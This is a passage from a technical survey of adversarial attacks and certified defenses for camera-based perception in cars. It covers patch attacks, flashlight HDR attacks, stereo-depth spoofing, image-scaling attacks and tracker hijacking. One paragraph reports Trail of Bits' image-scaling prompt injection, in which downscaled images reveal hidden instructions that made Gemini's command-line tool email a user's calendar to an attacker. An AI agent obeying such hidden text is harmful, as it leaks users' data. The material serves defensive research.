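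The simplest version makes these ranges too wide because it treats neurons as varying independently. If two neurons both pass on the first pixel value and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but the computed range is −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up over many layers. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no method of this kind had worked on networks large enough for ImageNet.

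### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a sealed box. It adds different random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all, and returns the most common label:

g(x) = argmax over c: P( f(x + η) = c ), with η ∼ N(0, σ²I)

Here f is any classifier, and η is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for every pixel value. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label under this noise and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer stays the same for every attack with an L2 size below

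R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With only two classes, the proof runs as follows:

1. An attack δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, which now has its center at x + δ instead of x.
2. The only known fact about f is that it gives the top label to a share p_A of the original cloud. The worst possible f is the one for which the top label loses as much of that share as possible when the cloud moves.
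3. A standard result from statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, implies that this worst f has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. To fit the known share, the boundary must lie Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from x.
4. After the move, the boundary is only Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations away. The top label therefore keeps a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).
5. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

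With noise of 0.5, a top-class probability of 0.9 and a runner-up at 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64. At worst, an attack of size 0.3 could lower the top label's probability from 90 to 75 percent, and one of size 0.64 could lower it to 50 percent. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from these two probabilities alone.

A radius of 0.64 is small for a full-size image. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224×224 color image by 8/255, the usual L∞ budget, gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 12, or 19 times the radius. Turning a black patch of 50×50 pixels white gives an L2 norm of about 87.

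The certificate also requires a lot of computation. Software can't compute p_A exactly for a neural network and must estimate it from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9 percent. At that level, 1,000 noisy copies that all get the same label show only that p_A is at least 0.993. With noise of 0.5, that limits the radius to 1.23, and 100,000 copies raise the limit only to 1.9. A driving network with 33 milliseconds per frame can't classify even 1,000 copies in that time.

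Larger radii require more noise, which also hides the picture from the classifier. These are the 2019 results on ImageNet:

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

An obvious remedy is to remove the noise before classifying. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) writes the combined function as f(x + η) = classify(denoise(x + η)) and notes that diffusion models, image generators that learn to turn noise into pictures step by step, denoise very well. Because the theorem assumes nothing about f, the proof covers the denoiser and the classifier together, even if different people trained them for different purposes. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses a typical pair, a ready-made diffusion model and a classifier with 88.6 percent accuracy on ImageNet. In 2023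 Carlini and others used denoising to reach a certified accuracy of 71 percent at a radius of 0.5, up from 49 percent in 2019.

The denoiser also adds errors. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traces some of them to the diffusion model misestimating the noise, which gives the classifier images unlike those it was trained on. Training the classifier to tolerate these errors raised certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to record levels.

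### Limiting how much a patch can affect

Patch attacks need a different kind of proof because the attacker can change the pixels inside the patch without limit but can't change the rest of the image. Early defences searched for the patch and erased or blurred it, but strong adaptive attacks defeated them. The first certified patch defence used bound propagation and reached 51.9 percent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a patch covering 0.4 percent of the image. Its clean accuracy was only 65.8 percent, and training it for ImageNet would have taken too much computation.

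Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, looked at why small patches have such large effects. Many classifiers compute scores for each cell of a grid and average them, as in the earlier banana and toaster example. Each cell's scores depend on a part of the image called its receptive field. In ResNet-50 this field measures 483×483 pixels, larger than the 224×224 image, so a small patch can influence most of the grid. A patch covering 3 percent of an ImageNet picture raised the share of cells with a wrong label from 60 to 84 percent, and the final label was wrong for 99.9 percent of pictures.

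PatchGuard uses networks with small receptive fields, such as 17×17 pixels. If the fields of neighboring cells start 8 pixels apart, a patch 32 pixels wide touches at most six cells in each direction, or 36 of the 676 cells for a 224×224 image. The attacker cannot influence the other 640.

Those 36 cells could still decide the average if their scores were extreme enough. PatchGuard therefore looks for a group of cells with suspiciously strong evidence for one class and removes that group before adding up the rest. This removes the attacker's scores if they are very high, and the clean cells outweigh them if they are modest. PatchGuard certifies a prediction by checking that the right label wins in either case, wherever the patch lies.

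The drawback is that a 17×17 window may show only a bit of fur. On ImageNet, PatchGuard reached a clean accuracy of 54.6 percent, while the best undefended classifiers at the time reached 80 to 90 percent. Its certified accuracy against a patch covering 2 percent of the image was 26.0 percent.

### Double masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) puts the masks on the image itself, so the defense works with any classifier. The masks have to be large enough, and close enough together, that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it lies. Masks m pixels wide, placed every s pixels, meet this condition for every patch up to p pixels wide if m is at least p + s − 1.

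Take a tiny image of 6×6 pixels and a patch of 2×2. With steps of 2, the masks must be 3 pixels wide. They cover rows 1–3, 3–5 or 4–6 and the same choices of columns, which makes nine masks. The image shows a banana, and the patch lies in rows 3–4 and columns 3–4, where only the central mask covers all of it. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Put each of the nine masks on the image in turn and classify the nine copies. If all the labels agree, return that label. Here the central mask removes the patch and gives "banana". At least part of the patch remains in the other eight copies, so the proof has to assume that the attacker controls their labels. Suppose that seven give "toaster" and the copy with the top-left mask gives "ostrich".
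2. Take each copy whose label differs from the majority and add each of the nine masks to it in turn. On the "ostrich" copy, adding the central mask removes the patch and gives "banana". The nine labels disagree, so the algorithm discards "ostrich". On the "banana" copy, the patch is already gone, and all nine additions give "banana". The algorithm returns this label.
3. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

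The proof's only condition is that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. The algorithm then can't return a wrong label, whatever the patch looks like. The first-round predictions can't all agree on a wrong label, because the mask that covers the patch gives the right one. A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because one of the added masks covers the patch and gives the right label. The algorithm also can't fall back on a wrong majority, because the right label would then be in the minority, pass the second round, and end the search before the fallback.

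PatchCleanser reached a certified accuracy of 62.1 percent on ImageNet against a patch covering 2 percent of the image. This result used 36 masks and a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of small blocks. Clean accuracy was 83.9 percent, compared with 84.8 percent for the undefended network. Certified accuracy fell to 20.5 percent for a patch of 112×112 pixels, a quarter of the image.

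Checking the condition requires the clean image and its true label, which are available for test data but not on the road. The 62.1 percent estimates how often the guarantee would hold, but a car cannot check whether it holds for the current frame.

In its most accurate setting, the defense took 672 milliseconds per image on the researchers' hardware. A faster setting took 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3 percent. An attack can also increase these times, even if it can't change the answer. A clean image usually needs only the first 36 classifications, but each copy with a minority label adds up to 36 more, for a total of 1,260 extra in the worst case. Xiang and colleagues describe a variant without this weakness, but its clean accuracy is lower. *PatchCURE* (2023) can also apply the masks to a feature map inside the network, which saves time because the earlier layers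 don't have to run again for every mask.

### Recovering the label or only raising an alarm

PatchCleanser provides certified recovery, which guarantees the right label despite the patch. Certified detection guarantees only a warning and needs just one round of masks. The system warns whenever a masked copy gets a different label from the full image. If the clean image gets the right label under each mask, a patch that causes a wrong label always triggers a warning, because the mask that covers the patch restores the right label. This condition is easier to meet than the one for recovery. With the same masks, Xiang and colleagues measured up to 74.3 percent certified accuracy for an existing detection method, although the settings that give the highest certified accuracy lower clean accuracy.

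The difference matters for judging *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which reports certified recovery from a single round of masks, with 75.5 percent certified accuracy on ImageNet compared with 62.1 percent for PatchCleanser. The method places the masks so that every possible patch lies fully under a fixed number of them, six in the main tests. If the labels disagree and one class has exactly six votes, the system returns that class. Otherwise, it returns the majority class.

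CertMask's theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that this voting rule finds the right label. If 36 masks give six votes for "banana" and 30 for "toaster", the rule correctly returns "banana". But if the attacker designs the patch so that one more copy gives "banana", the count is 7 to 29, no class has exactly six votes, and the rule returns "toaster". A certificate would have to rule this out. The reported 75.5 percent is close to the 74.3 percent for detection, which suggests that it measures the easier condition. Until someone proves the voting rule correct, CertMask is better evidence for detection than for recovery.

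HiCert is a detection method. The one-mask check can't certify an image if even one masked copy gets a wrong label, but Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) observe in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* that in many such images the wrong labels have low confidence. HiCert therefore allows wrong labels on masked copies of the clean image if their confidence is below a threshold τ. To compensate, it warns when a masked copy disagrees with the full image or when a copy agrees with confidence below τ.

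The proof relies on the copy whose mask covers the patch being the same with and without the attack. If this copy has the right label, it disagrees with the attacker's label and triggers a warning. If it has a wrong label, its confidence is below τ, so it triggers a warning even if it matches the attacker's label.

These are the results on ImageNet for a patch covering 2 percent of the image, with a classifier whose clean accuracy is 82.5 percent:

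| Detection rule | Certified accuracy | False alarms on correctly classified clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain one-mask check | 69.3% | 16.0% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% |

A detector that always warned would certify every image and be useless, and the last row comes close to that. A more practical measure is the share of all images that are correct, certified and free of warnings, which is 69.3 percent for the plain check but 42.4 percent for HiCert at τ = 0.8. However, among clean images without a warning, 97.5 percent have the right label with HiCert, compared with 91.3 percent with the plain check. HiCert may therefore suit an airport checkpoint, where a person can inspect the flagged cases, better than it suits a car.

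*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) deals with images that may already contain a patch. A deployed system could run PatchCleanser's two-mask check on such images, using its own label in place of the true one. Zhou, Wei and colleagues prove that this check always fails when a patch has changed the label of a certified image, because masking the patch restores the original label. The algorithm may still return the right label, but the system can't tell whether that label is safe to rely on.

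MRCert examines copies with up to four masks, because an image with one patch, plus any patch that an attacker might add to it, can contain two. If its check succeeds, the label is the one that the system would have given without the patch. This assumes that the image contains at most one patch of the allowed size, and the label could still have been wrong from the start. The last column shows how often MRCert can guarantee a certificate even after an attacker has added a patch:

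| Method and patch width (ImageNet) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Still certified after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE, 16 pixels | 81.6% | 63.5% | Impossible |
| MRCert, 16 pixels | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| PatchCURE, 32 pixels | 81.4% | 53.4% | Impossible |
| MRCert, 32 pixels | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

In a test with actual 16-pixel patches, MRCert returned a correct, certified label for 35.1 percent of the images that the patches had caused the undefended classifier to misclassify. PatchCURE couldn't certify any of them. This makes MRCert more useful in a larger system, where a later module can act on a certificate that arrives with the label, but most attacked images still arrive without one.

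### Detectors and images with several labels

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) extended masking to object detectors under hiding attacks. It draws a series of horizontal and vertical lines across the image. For each line, it blanks out everything on one side and runs the detector on the rest, then does the same for the other side. If a stop sign lies in columns 400 to 460 and a patch in columns 300 to 350, blanking out everything left of column 375 removes the whole patch and leaves the sign untouched. The defender doesn't need to know the patch's size, shape or position in advance.

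The system then adds boxes found only in the masked images to those from the full image and merges duplicates. It can certify an object if, for every allowed position of the patch, at least one masked image without the patch still yields a good enough box. This is hardest when the patch is on the object, because a line that removes the patch also removes part of the object. The guarantee doesn't cover appearing attacks, since ObjectSeeker keeps the boxes from the full image, including any that a patch created.

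*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extended certificates to multi-label classifiers. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no problem and applies a single-label defence, such as PatchCleanser, to each. Suppose a picture contains a person, a bicycle and a dog, and the proof succeeds for every class except the dog and two absent classes. Under any attack within the budget, the classifier then reports at least two of the three real objects and at most two false ones. Certified recall, the guaranteed share of real objects found, is 2/3. Certified precision, the guaranteed share of reports that are correct, is 2/4.

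On MS-COCO, PatchDEMUX has an average precision of 85.3 percent on clean images and a certified average precision of 44.9 percent, while an undefended model reaches 91.1 percent on clean images. Adding up the worst case for each class is too pessimistic, because a single patch can't be in two places. If a patch could hide a dog only from the top left corner and create a false cat only from the bottom right, it couldn't do both. Jacob and colleagues use these location limits to get tighter bounds.

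### Two patches

A certificate for one patch gives no protection against two, even if they are smaller. In the 6×6 example, if there is a patch in each of two opposite corners, no single mask covers both, so each of the nine copies in the first round still contains at least one patch. If either patch alone makes the classifier output "toaster", all nine labels agree and PatchCleanser returns "toaster" at the first step. The one-mask check for detection fails in the same way and raises no alarm.

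To handle two patches, the defender has to treat each pair of masks as a single mask. With 36 masks, the defender has to classify the image under 666 combinations in the first round instead of 36. The certificate requires the right label under any four masks instead of any two, which raises the number of combinations to check from 666 to 66,711.

Accuracy also falls, because four masks hide more of the picture. On 500 ImageNet images, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was 63.2 percent against one patch covering 2 percent of the image, but 45.8 percent against two patches of 1 percent each, although the attacker controls the same number of pixels in both cases. Certified accuracy was 68.2 percent against a square patch covering 1 percent of the image and 49.8 percent against any rectangle of that area. Zhou and colleagues found that PatchCURE, a later method, couldn't certify any image against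 two larger patches of 48×48 pixels each.

*SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) gave up the proof to avoid this growth in computation. Its detector uses the first layer of the network, where patches tend to produce dense clusters of strongly active neurons. Earlier detectors often used one fixed threshold for "strongly active", so an attacker could design a patch to stay just below it. SpaNN applies a series of thresholds, clusters the neurons that remain at each one, and records how the number and spread of the clusters change as the threshold rises. A small network then uses these curves to detect whether the image contains patches. Images with one, two or four patches all produce curves that differ from those of clean images, and the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of patches.

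SpaNN detected attacks with at least 86 percent accuracy for object detectors and 97 percent for classifiers, whatever the number of patches. It could therefore be wrong about up to one image in seven in the object-detection tests, and it warns of an attack but doesn't correct the model's answer. Byrd Victorica and colleagues also tested it against an adaptive attacker, but the history of such defenses gives good reason to expect stronger attacks later.

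Results on familiar patches can also be a poor guide to results on new ones. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained patch detectors on features from two networks, VGG16 and a newer vision transformer. VGG16 features worked better on patches seen in training, with accuracy close to 100 percent in many tests, but vision transformer features worked better on unfamiliar patches. Kumar and Agarwal also found that ordinary image noise makes patches more effective. Against ResNet-50, adding noise raised the patches' average success rate from 7 percent to about 30 percent.

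### From a certified detector to a safe car

A detector's certificate covers one frame, while a tracker works with a sequence of frames. Suppose that, in a recorded approach to a stop sign, the tracker keeps the sign on its list as long as the detector finds it at least once in any five consecutive frames. If at least one frame in every such group has a certificate, no patch within the budget can make the tracker drop the sign. This proof covers both modules, but it depends on which frames have certificates, and an average doesn't show that. If 80 percent of the 67 frames before the braking point have one, 13 frames don't, and those could easily come in a row because neighboring frames look alike.

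Each randomized smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and these chances also add up. If each certificate holds with 99.9 percent confidence, the chance that at least one of 67 is wrong can be nearly 7 percent.

The proof also applies only to the recorded drive. If a patch shifts a box and the car brakes slightly later, the next frame differs from the recorded one, and the recorded frame's certificate doesn't cover it. This problem doesn't arise if the detector's entire output is provably the same with and without the patch. The tracker and planner then do what they would have done without the patch, the next frame is the same apart from the patch, and the same argument applies to each later frame.

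ObjectSeeker's guarantee is weaker. It ensures that the sign stays detected, but the sign's box may move and false boxes may appear. A planner that estimates distance from the box's height would place the sign twice as far away if that height were halved. To prove that the car stops, an engineer would also have to show that the tracker and planner behave safely for every output the detector's certificate allows.

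Zhou and colleagues suggest that a system with certified detection use images without a warning as normal and switch to a fallback for the rest. For certified images, this guarantees that no wrong label caused by a patch reaches the planner without a warning. The car's safety then depends on another module, the fallback. With HiCert at τ = 0.8, about half of the correctly classified clean images in the ImageNet test would trigger the fallback. An attacker who only wants the car to slow down or stop may be able to do so by triggering warnings.

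Smoothing could in principle certify a whole chain, as it does for the denoiser and the classifier. The function f would then take in a series of recorded frames and output the decision whether to brake. Software would run the chain thousands of times, adding new noise to all the frames each time, and take a vote. But the radius limits the total change across all the frames. If an attacker spread the change evenly over 67 frames, a radius of 0.64 would allow an L2 change of only 0.08 in each, or about a twentieth of one brightness step per pixel value. A sticker on the sign would change a single frame by more than that.

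## 2019 onward: Attacks on resizing, tracking and other steps between modules

The attacks described so far mostly target the network that labels an image or finds the objects in it, but an attacker can also target the steps before and after that network. Each of these steps works only if some assumption about its input holds, such as that the light stays steady while the camera takes a picture, or that a shrunken photograph still shows the same thing. These assumptions nearly always hold, so engineers often don't check them. An attacker who violates one may not need to fool the network.

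### Merging exposures

Many cameras use a form of high dynamic range (HDR) imaging that merges several pictures taken in quick succession with different exposure times. Short exposures keep detail in bright areas such as headlights, and long ones keep detail in shadows. The method works only if the lighting stays the same from the first exposure to the last. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, broke this condition with a 2-watt flashlight that pulses 120 times a second.

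Representative exposure times are 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. Under steady light, the longest exposure collects about 62 times as much light as the shortest, and the merging software relies on that ratio. The flashlight sends a pulse every 8.3 milliseconds. If the pulses are brief, the longest exposure catches about six of them and the shortest usually catches none, so the brightness of the pictures no longer follows that ratio. The attacker doesn't have to know the exposure times or synchronize the light with them.

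The clearest result comes from a home security camera, the Wyze Battery Cam Pro. In a dark room with no light shining at the camera, the median brightness of its picture was 11.2. A steady light raised this to 68.2 and random flashing raised it to 81.5, but the pulsed light lowered it to 9.0. In all ten trials with the pulsed light, the camera also switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp, as it does when its picture is too dark. It did so in none of the 20 trials with steady or random light.

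On an iPhone 16 Pro, half the frames lost at least 80 percent of their brightness compared with steady light, and a quarter lost that much compared with random flashing. Other cameras mostly produced brighter pictures or lost contrast. Domeke and colleagues also tested a camera that does not merge exposures. Between 27 and 30 percent of its frames lost at least half their brightness, though few lost 80 percent, so some of the effect comes from flashing light in general.

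The researchers also tried the attack on a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs the open-source software OpenPilot. The car was parked, with the flashlight 3 meters in front of the camera. OpenPilot normally displayed a green path on an empty road and a red one when an object was in the way. Under the pulsed light it displayed neither. In the recorded video, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23 percent of frames, while a pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter, with glare around the light. The researchers didn't check OpenPilot's internal list of objects, so the test doesn't show whether a moving car would have hit the cone. In simulation the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 meters and almost vanished in daylight, so the attack is mainly a threat at short range and at night.

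A natural defense is to compare the exposures before merging them and leave out any that doesn't fit. In 756 simulated night scenes, such a filter found the corrupted exposure every time and cut the median brightness error from 60 to 13 percent. The test was easy because only the longest exposure was ever corrupted and the attacker did not try to get past the filter. The filter also took 109 milliseconds per picture, over three times the limit for a camera running at 30 frames a second, though the code was unoptimized.

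### Measuring depth with two cameras

A stereo camera estimates distance much as two eyes do. Software finds the same point in the left and right images and measures how far it has shifted sideways, a distance called the disparity. The depth z then follows from the focal length f, the spacing b between the lenses and the disparity d:

z = f · b / d

For a stereo camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 30 centimeters apart, a point with a disparity of 20 pixels is 15 meters away. This calculation depends on matching the point correctly between the two images. Suppose the point is on a fence with stripes that repeat every 10 pixels. Its patch in the left image looks the same as patches in the right image at disparities of 10, 20 and 30 pixels, which correspond to distances of 30, 15 and 10 meters. If the software picks the wrong stripe, it can report a distance of 10 or 30 meters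 instead of 15.

Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). When they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, the car behind it estimated that part of the vehicle was closer than it was, by enough to trigger braking. A small patch of the pattern can be enough. The announcement gives no success rates. Rampazzi says ordinary fences can cause the same error, which makes it a safety problem even without an attacker. The team's defense for conventional algorithms recognizes repeated patterns and keeps the software from choosing a wrong match. For AI models, the team changed the models rather than adding more striped pictures to the training data.

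An attacker can also optimize the pattern. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes printed patches meant to make a surface disappear from the depth estimate. Arranging the repeated textures in a grid with regular gaps made the patches much more effective. The paper reports that they worked on two quite different neural networks for stereo depth and on Intel RealSense depth cameras. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a pattern that covers a whole object and blends it into the background in the depth estimate. In a full perception system, this led to missed obstacles and faulty path planning.

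Light can create a false match as well. *DoubleStar* (2021) analyzes an attack with two light sources a distance s apart, in which the software matches the left camera's view of one light with the right camera's view of the other. For lights at a true depth z, the false obstacle appears at

z′ = b / (b + s) · z

With the same 30-centimeter lens spacing and lights 60 centimeters apart, two lights at 15 meters produce an obstacle at 5 meters.

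A second camera does not protect a stereo system against damage to the first, because the software needs both images to find a match. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tested this by marking the cover of one lens in a commercial stereo camera. The depth estimate was stable and close to the measured distance with clean covers, but became wrong with one marked cover, even though the other camera still had a clear view. Adversarial training did not stop an attacker who re-optimized the marks for the retrained model.

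### Why a shrunken image can show something else

Software usually shrinks a picture before a network receives it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, made a picture of sheep that turned into a white wolf when an image-recognition program shrank it from 224×672 to 224×224 pixels. The network then correctly labeled the smaller image "white wolf".

The trick works because many shrinking methods read only some of the pixels. The simplest, nearest-neighbor scaling, copies one pixel from each block and ignores the rest. Take a bright image of 4×4 pixels, all with brightness 200, that software will shrink to 2×2 by copying the top left pixel of each block. The attacker changes only those four pixels:

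| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 20 | 200 | 180 | 200 |
| Row 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Row 3 | 180 | 200 | 20 | 200 |
| Row 4 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The small image has pixel values of 20 and 180 in its first row and 180 and 20 in its second, so it shows a strong dark diagonal, while 14 of the 16 pixels in the large image are still bright. If software shrinks a larger image tenfold in each direction, the attacker needs to change only one pixel in a hundred.

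Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out the general rule. Let β be the scaling ratio, such as 10 for a tenfold reduction, and let σ be the width in pixels of the window that the method reads for each new pixel. The share r of the original pixels that affect the result is at most

r ≤ (σₕ · σᵥ) / (βₕ · βᵥ)

where h and v stand for the horizontal and vertical directions. Xiao and colleagues mention a set of NVIDIA driving models that took images of 200×66 pixels, while the recommended cameras mostly produced 1928×1208. The ratios are 9.6 and 18.3. Bilinear scaling, the default in most of the software they examined, reads a window two pixels wide in common libraries, so at most 2.3 percent of the camera's pixels would have reached the network.

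To hide a target image T inside a source image S, the attacker looks for the smallest change Δ that produces T after shrinking:

minimize ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

Making an image that turns into a different one when shrunk is much easier than attacking a neural network, because shrinking is a weighted sum of pixels and standard software can solve the problem. The attacker needs to know the scaling method and the final size but nothing about the model. Even a network that withstood every adversarial example would fail, because the shrunken image is an ordinary picture of something different from the original.

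Quiring and colleagues tested attacks on the image libraries OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow. In nearly every case, the network gave the shrunken image the label of the hidden picture. They then showed the large images to 36 people. When the scaling ratio was above 5, most noticed nothing wrong with the images made for OpenCV and TensorFlow. They always spotted the hidden picture in images made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, because Pillow widens its window as the ratio grows, which forces the attacker to change far more pixels.

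This suggests two fixes. One is area scaling, which averages every pixel in a block. In the example it gives 155 and 195 in the first row and 195 and 155 in the second, so the strong diagonal becomes a faint one. The other fix works with any scaling method. It replaces each pixel that the method will read with the median of the surrounding pixels that the method won't read. Those are all 200 in the example, so the diagonal disappears. To get around this, an attacker would have to change about half the pixels in each window, which is hard to hide. Both fixes take some time, and averaging can blur details that the network needs.

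Xiao and colleagues had suggested bicubic scaling as a safer choice, but in OpenCV and TensorFlow the bicubic window is always 4 pixels wide, so the attack still works if the image is large enough. Detecting the attack proved harder than preventing it. Early detectors shrank an image, enlarged it again and compared the result with the original. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (Quiring and Rieck, 2020) showed that these detectors missed small hidden patterns. The later detectors in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reliably find attacks that replace the whole picture, even if the attacker knows how the detector works.

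### The same attack in AI products

*Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) reported successful scaling attacks on image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, although the attackers didn't know how these services shrank images. In a TU Braunschweig press release from August 2020, Konrad Rieck said that there had been no reports of real attacks and that he hoped the new defense would keep it that way.

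Five years later, the security company Trail of Bits found the weakness in several products built on large AI models. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* describes images that look harmless at full size but show written instructions once the product shrinks them. The attack worked on Google's Gemini command-line tool, Gemini's web interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone and the AI agent Genspark. In the command-line test, the hidden text made the tool send the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The tool did not ask for confirmation because the configuration the researchers used approved every action automatically.

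The researchers first had to find out how each product shrank images, so they sent in test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles. Vertex AI Studio made the attack harder to notice because it showed the user the full-size image but gave the model the small one. Trail of Bits advises developers to limit upload size instead of shrinking images, show users the exact image the model receives, and require confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

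Trail of Bits considers searching for a safe scaling method a weak defense, which seems to contradict the 2020 results. Both positions are reasonable. A developer who controls the only resizing step can largely prevent these attacks with area scaling or the median filter. In a product assembled from several companies' software, a developer may not know how many times the image gets resized, or by what, but a preview of the final image would still reveal the problem.

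Cars are less exposed because the attacker has to set individual pixels. Someone who can only print a sign has no practical way to line up its details with the few pixels the software will read.

### Too many boxes

Non-maximum suppression is fast because most of the boxes it receives are usually duplicates. Suppose the detector proposes ten boxes for one car. The software compares the best box with the other nine and deletes them all, making nine comparisons. If the ten boxes don't overlap, it deletes none and has to compare every pair, making 45 comparisons.

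Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, computed a single pattern that causes this worst case when added to any frame. They optimized it to raise the confidence of weak boxes until they pass the detector's threshold, to shrink the boxes so that they don't overlap, and to keep the boxes around real objects in place so that nobody notices the attack. These goals conflict. With no weight on the last goal, about 19,200 boxes reached the duplicate-removal step, but the detector found only 18 percent of the objects it had found before. With a better balance, it still found 77 percent of them, and processing took 45 percent longer. In a test on video, the rate fell from about 40 to 16 frames a second.

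The worst-case time grows with the square of the number of boxes, as the example with ten boxes suggests, although Shapira and colleagues describe the growth as factorial. This means 19,200 boxes need at most 184 million comparisons. That is a lot for a step that normally takes almost no time, but an engineer can prevent it by capping the number of boxes, as many detectors already do.

### When a tracker creates and deletes objects

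Detectors sometimes miss a real object or report a false one, so the tracker doesn't act on a single frame. According to Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, a tracker usually adds an object to its list only after the detector has found it in H frames in a row, and deletes it only after R frames in a row without a matching box. At 30 frames a second, a common recommendation is H = 6 (0.2 seconds) and R = 60 (2 seconds).

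These rules make life hard for an attacker who only hides an object from the detector. Suppose that a stop sign is already on the tracker's list and that an attack hides it in 98 percent of frames, independently of one another. The chance that the detector misses it in 60 given frames in a row is

0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30

so the attack fails in most attempts. If it hides the sign in 90 percent of frames, the chance is 0.2 percent. Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack on the detector alone needs a success rate of over 98 percent, since one detection in 60 frames keeps the object on the list. The best road test they knew of, by Zhao and colleagues, had reached 72 percent.

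The timing of the attack matters a great deal. If it already works before the tracker has registered the sign, the tracker's rules help the attacker, because the detector has to find the sign six times in a row. If the attack hides the sign in only half of the 67 frames before the braking point, again at random, the chance that six detections in a row never occur is about 60 percent. This estimate treats frames as independent, but a detector that finds a sign in one real frame will probably find it in the next, so runs of six are more common than the estimate suggests. That may help explain why the simulated car studied by Wang and colleagues stopped even when an attack hid the sign in most frames.

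### Hijacking a tracker

Jia and colleagues found that an attacker can do better by moving a box than by deleting it. Their attack uses a patch on the back of the car in front:

1. In one frame, the patch makes the detector miss the car and report a box of similar size slightly to one side.
2. The false box is close enough to the expected position that the tracker accepts it as the same car. The tracker concludes that the car has started to move sideways.
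3. After one or more such frames, the attack stops and the detector finds the real car again. The tracker now expects the car to be somewhere else, so the real box no longer matches.
4. The old entry continues sideways as a ghost for up to R frames. The tracker treats the real car as a new object and leaves it off the list for H frames.

The cause is the tracker's own motion estimate. Most trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts where each object will be in the next frame and then corrects the prediction when a new box arrives. It corrects both the position and the speed, and the speed goes into the next prediction. Suppose that a car's box is 100 pixels wide, centered at 300, and not moving in the image. The filter shifts its position estimate 60 percent of the way toward each new box and adds 30 percent of the gap to its speed estimate. The tracker accepts a box if its overlap with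 the prediction is at least 0.3. In each attacked frame, the attacker places the false box 40 pixels to the right of the prediction:

| Frame | Predicted center | Center of the detected box | Corrected center | Estimated speed (pixels per frame) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, attacked | 300 | 340 | 324 | 12 |
| 2, attacked | 336 | 376 | 360 | 24 |
| 3, normal | 384 | 300 | No match | 24 |

In the third frame, the real box is 84 pixels from the prediction, so their overlap is only 0.09. If the tracker had not estimated speed, it would have predicted 348, the overlap would have been 0.35, and it would have found the car again. But the tracker needs the speed estimate to match fast-moving objects from one frame to the next. Strictly limiting sudden sideways motion isn't an easy fix either, because a car that really does cut in front produces much the same measurements.

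Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 20 video clips of real traffic. In half of the clips, they made the tracker place a parked car in the path of the vehicle with the camera, which could make that vehicle brake hard. In the other half, they made it place a car ahead outside that path, which could lead to a collision. The attack needed two to three frames on average and succeeded almost every time with three. Attacking a single frame worked in 30 to 50 percent of attempts, depending on how strongly the filter relied on new boxes. An attack that only hid the car for three frames succeeded at most 25 percent of the time.

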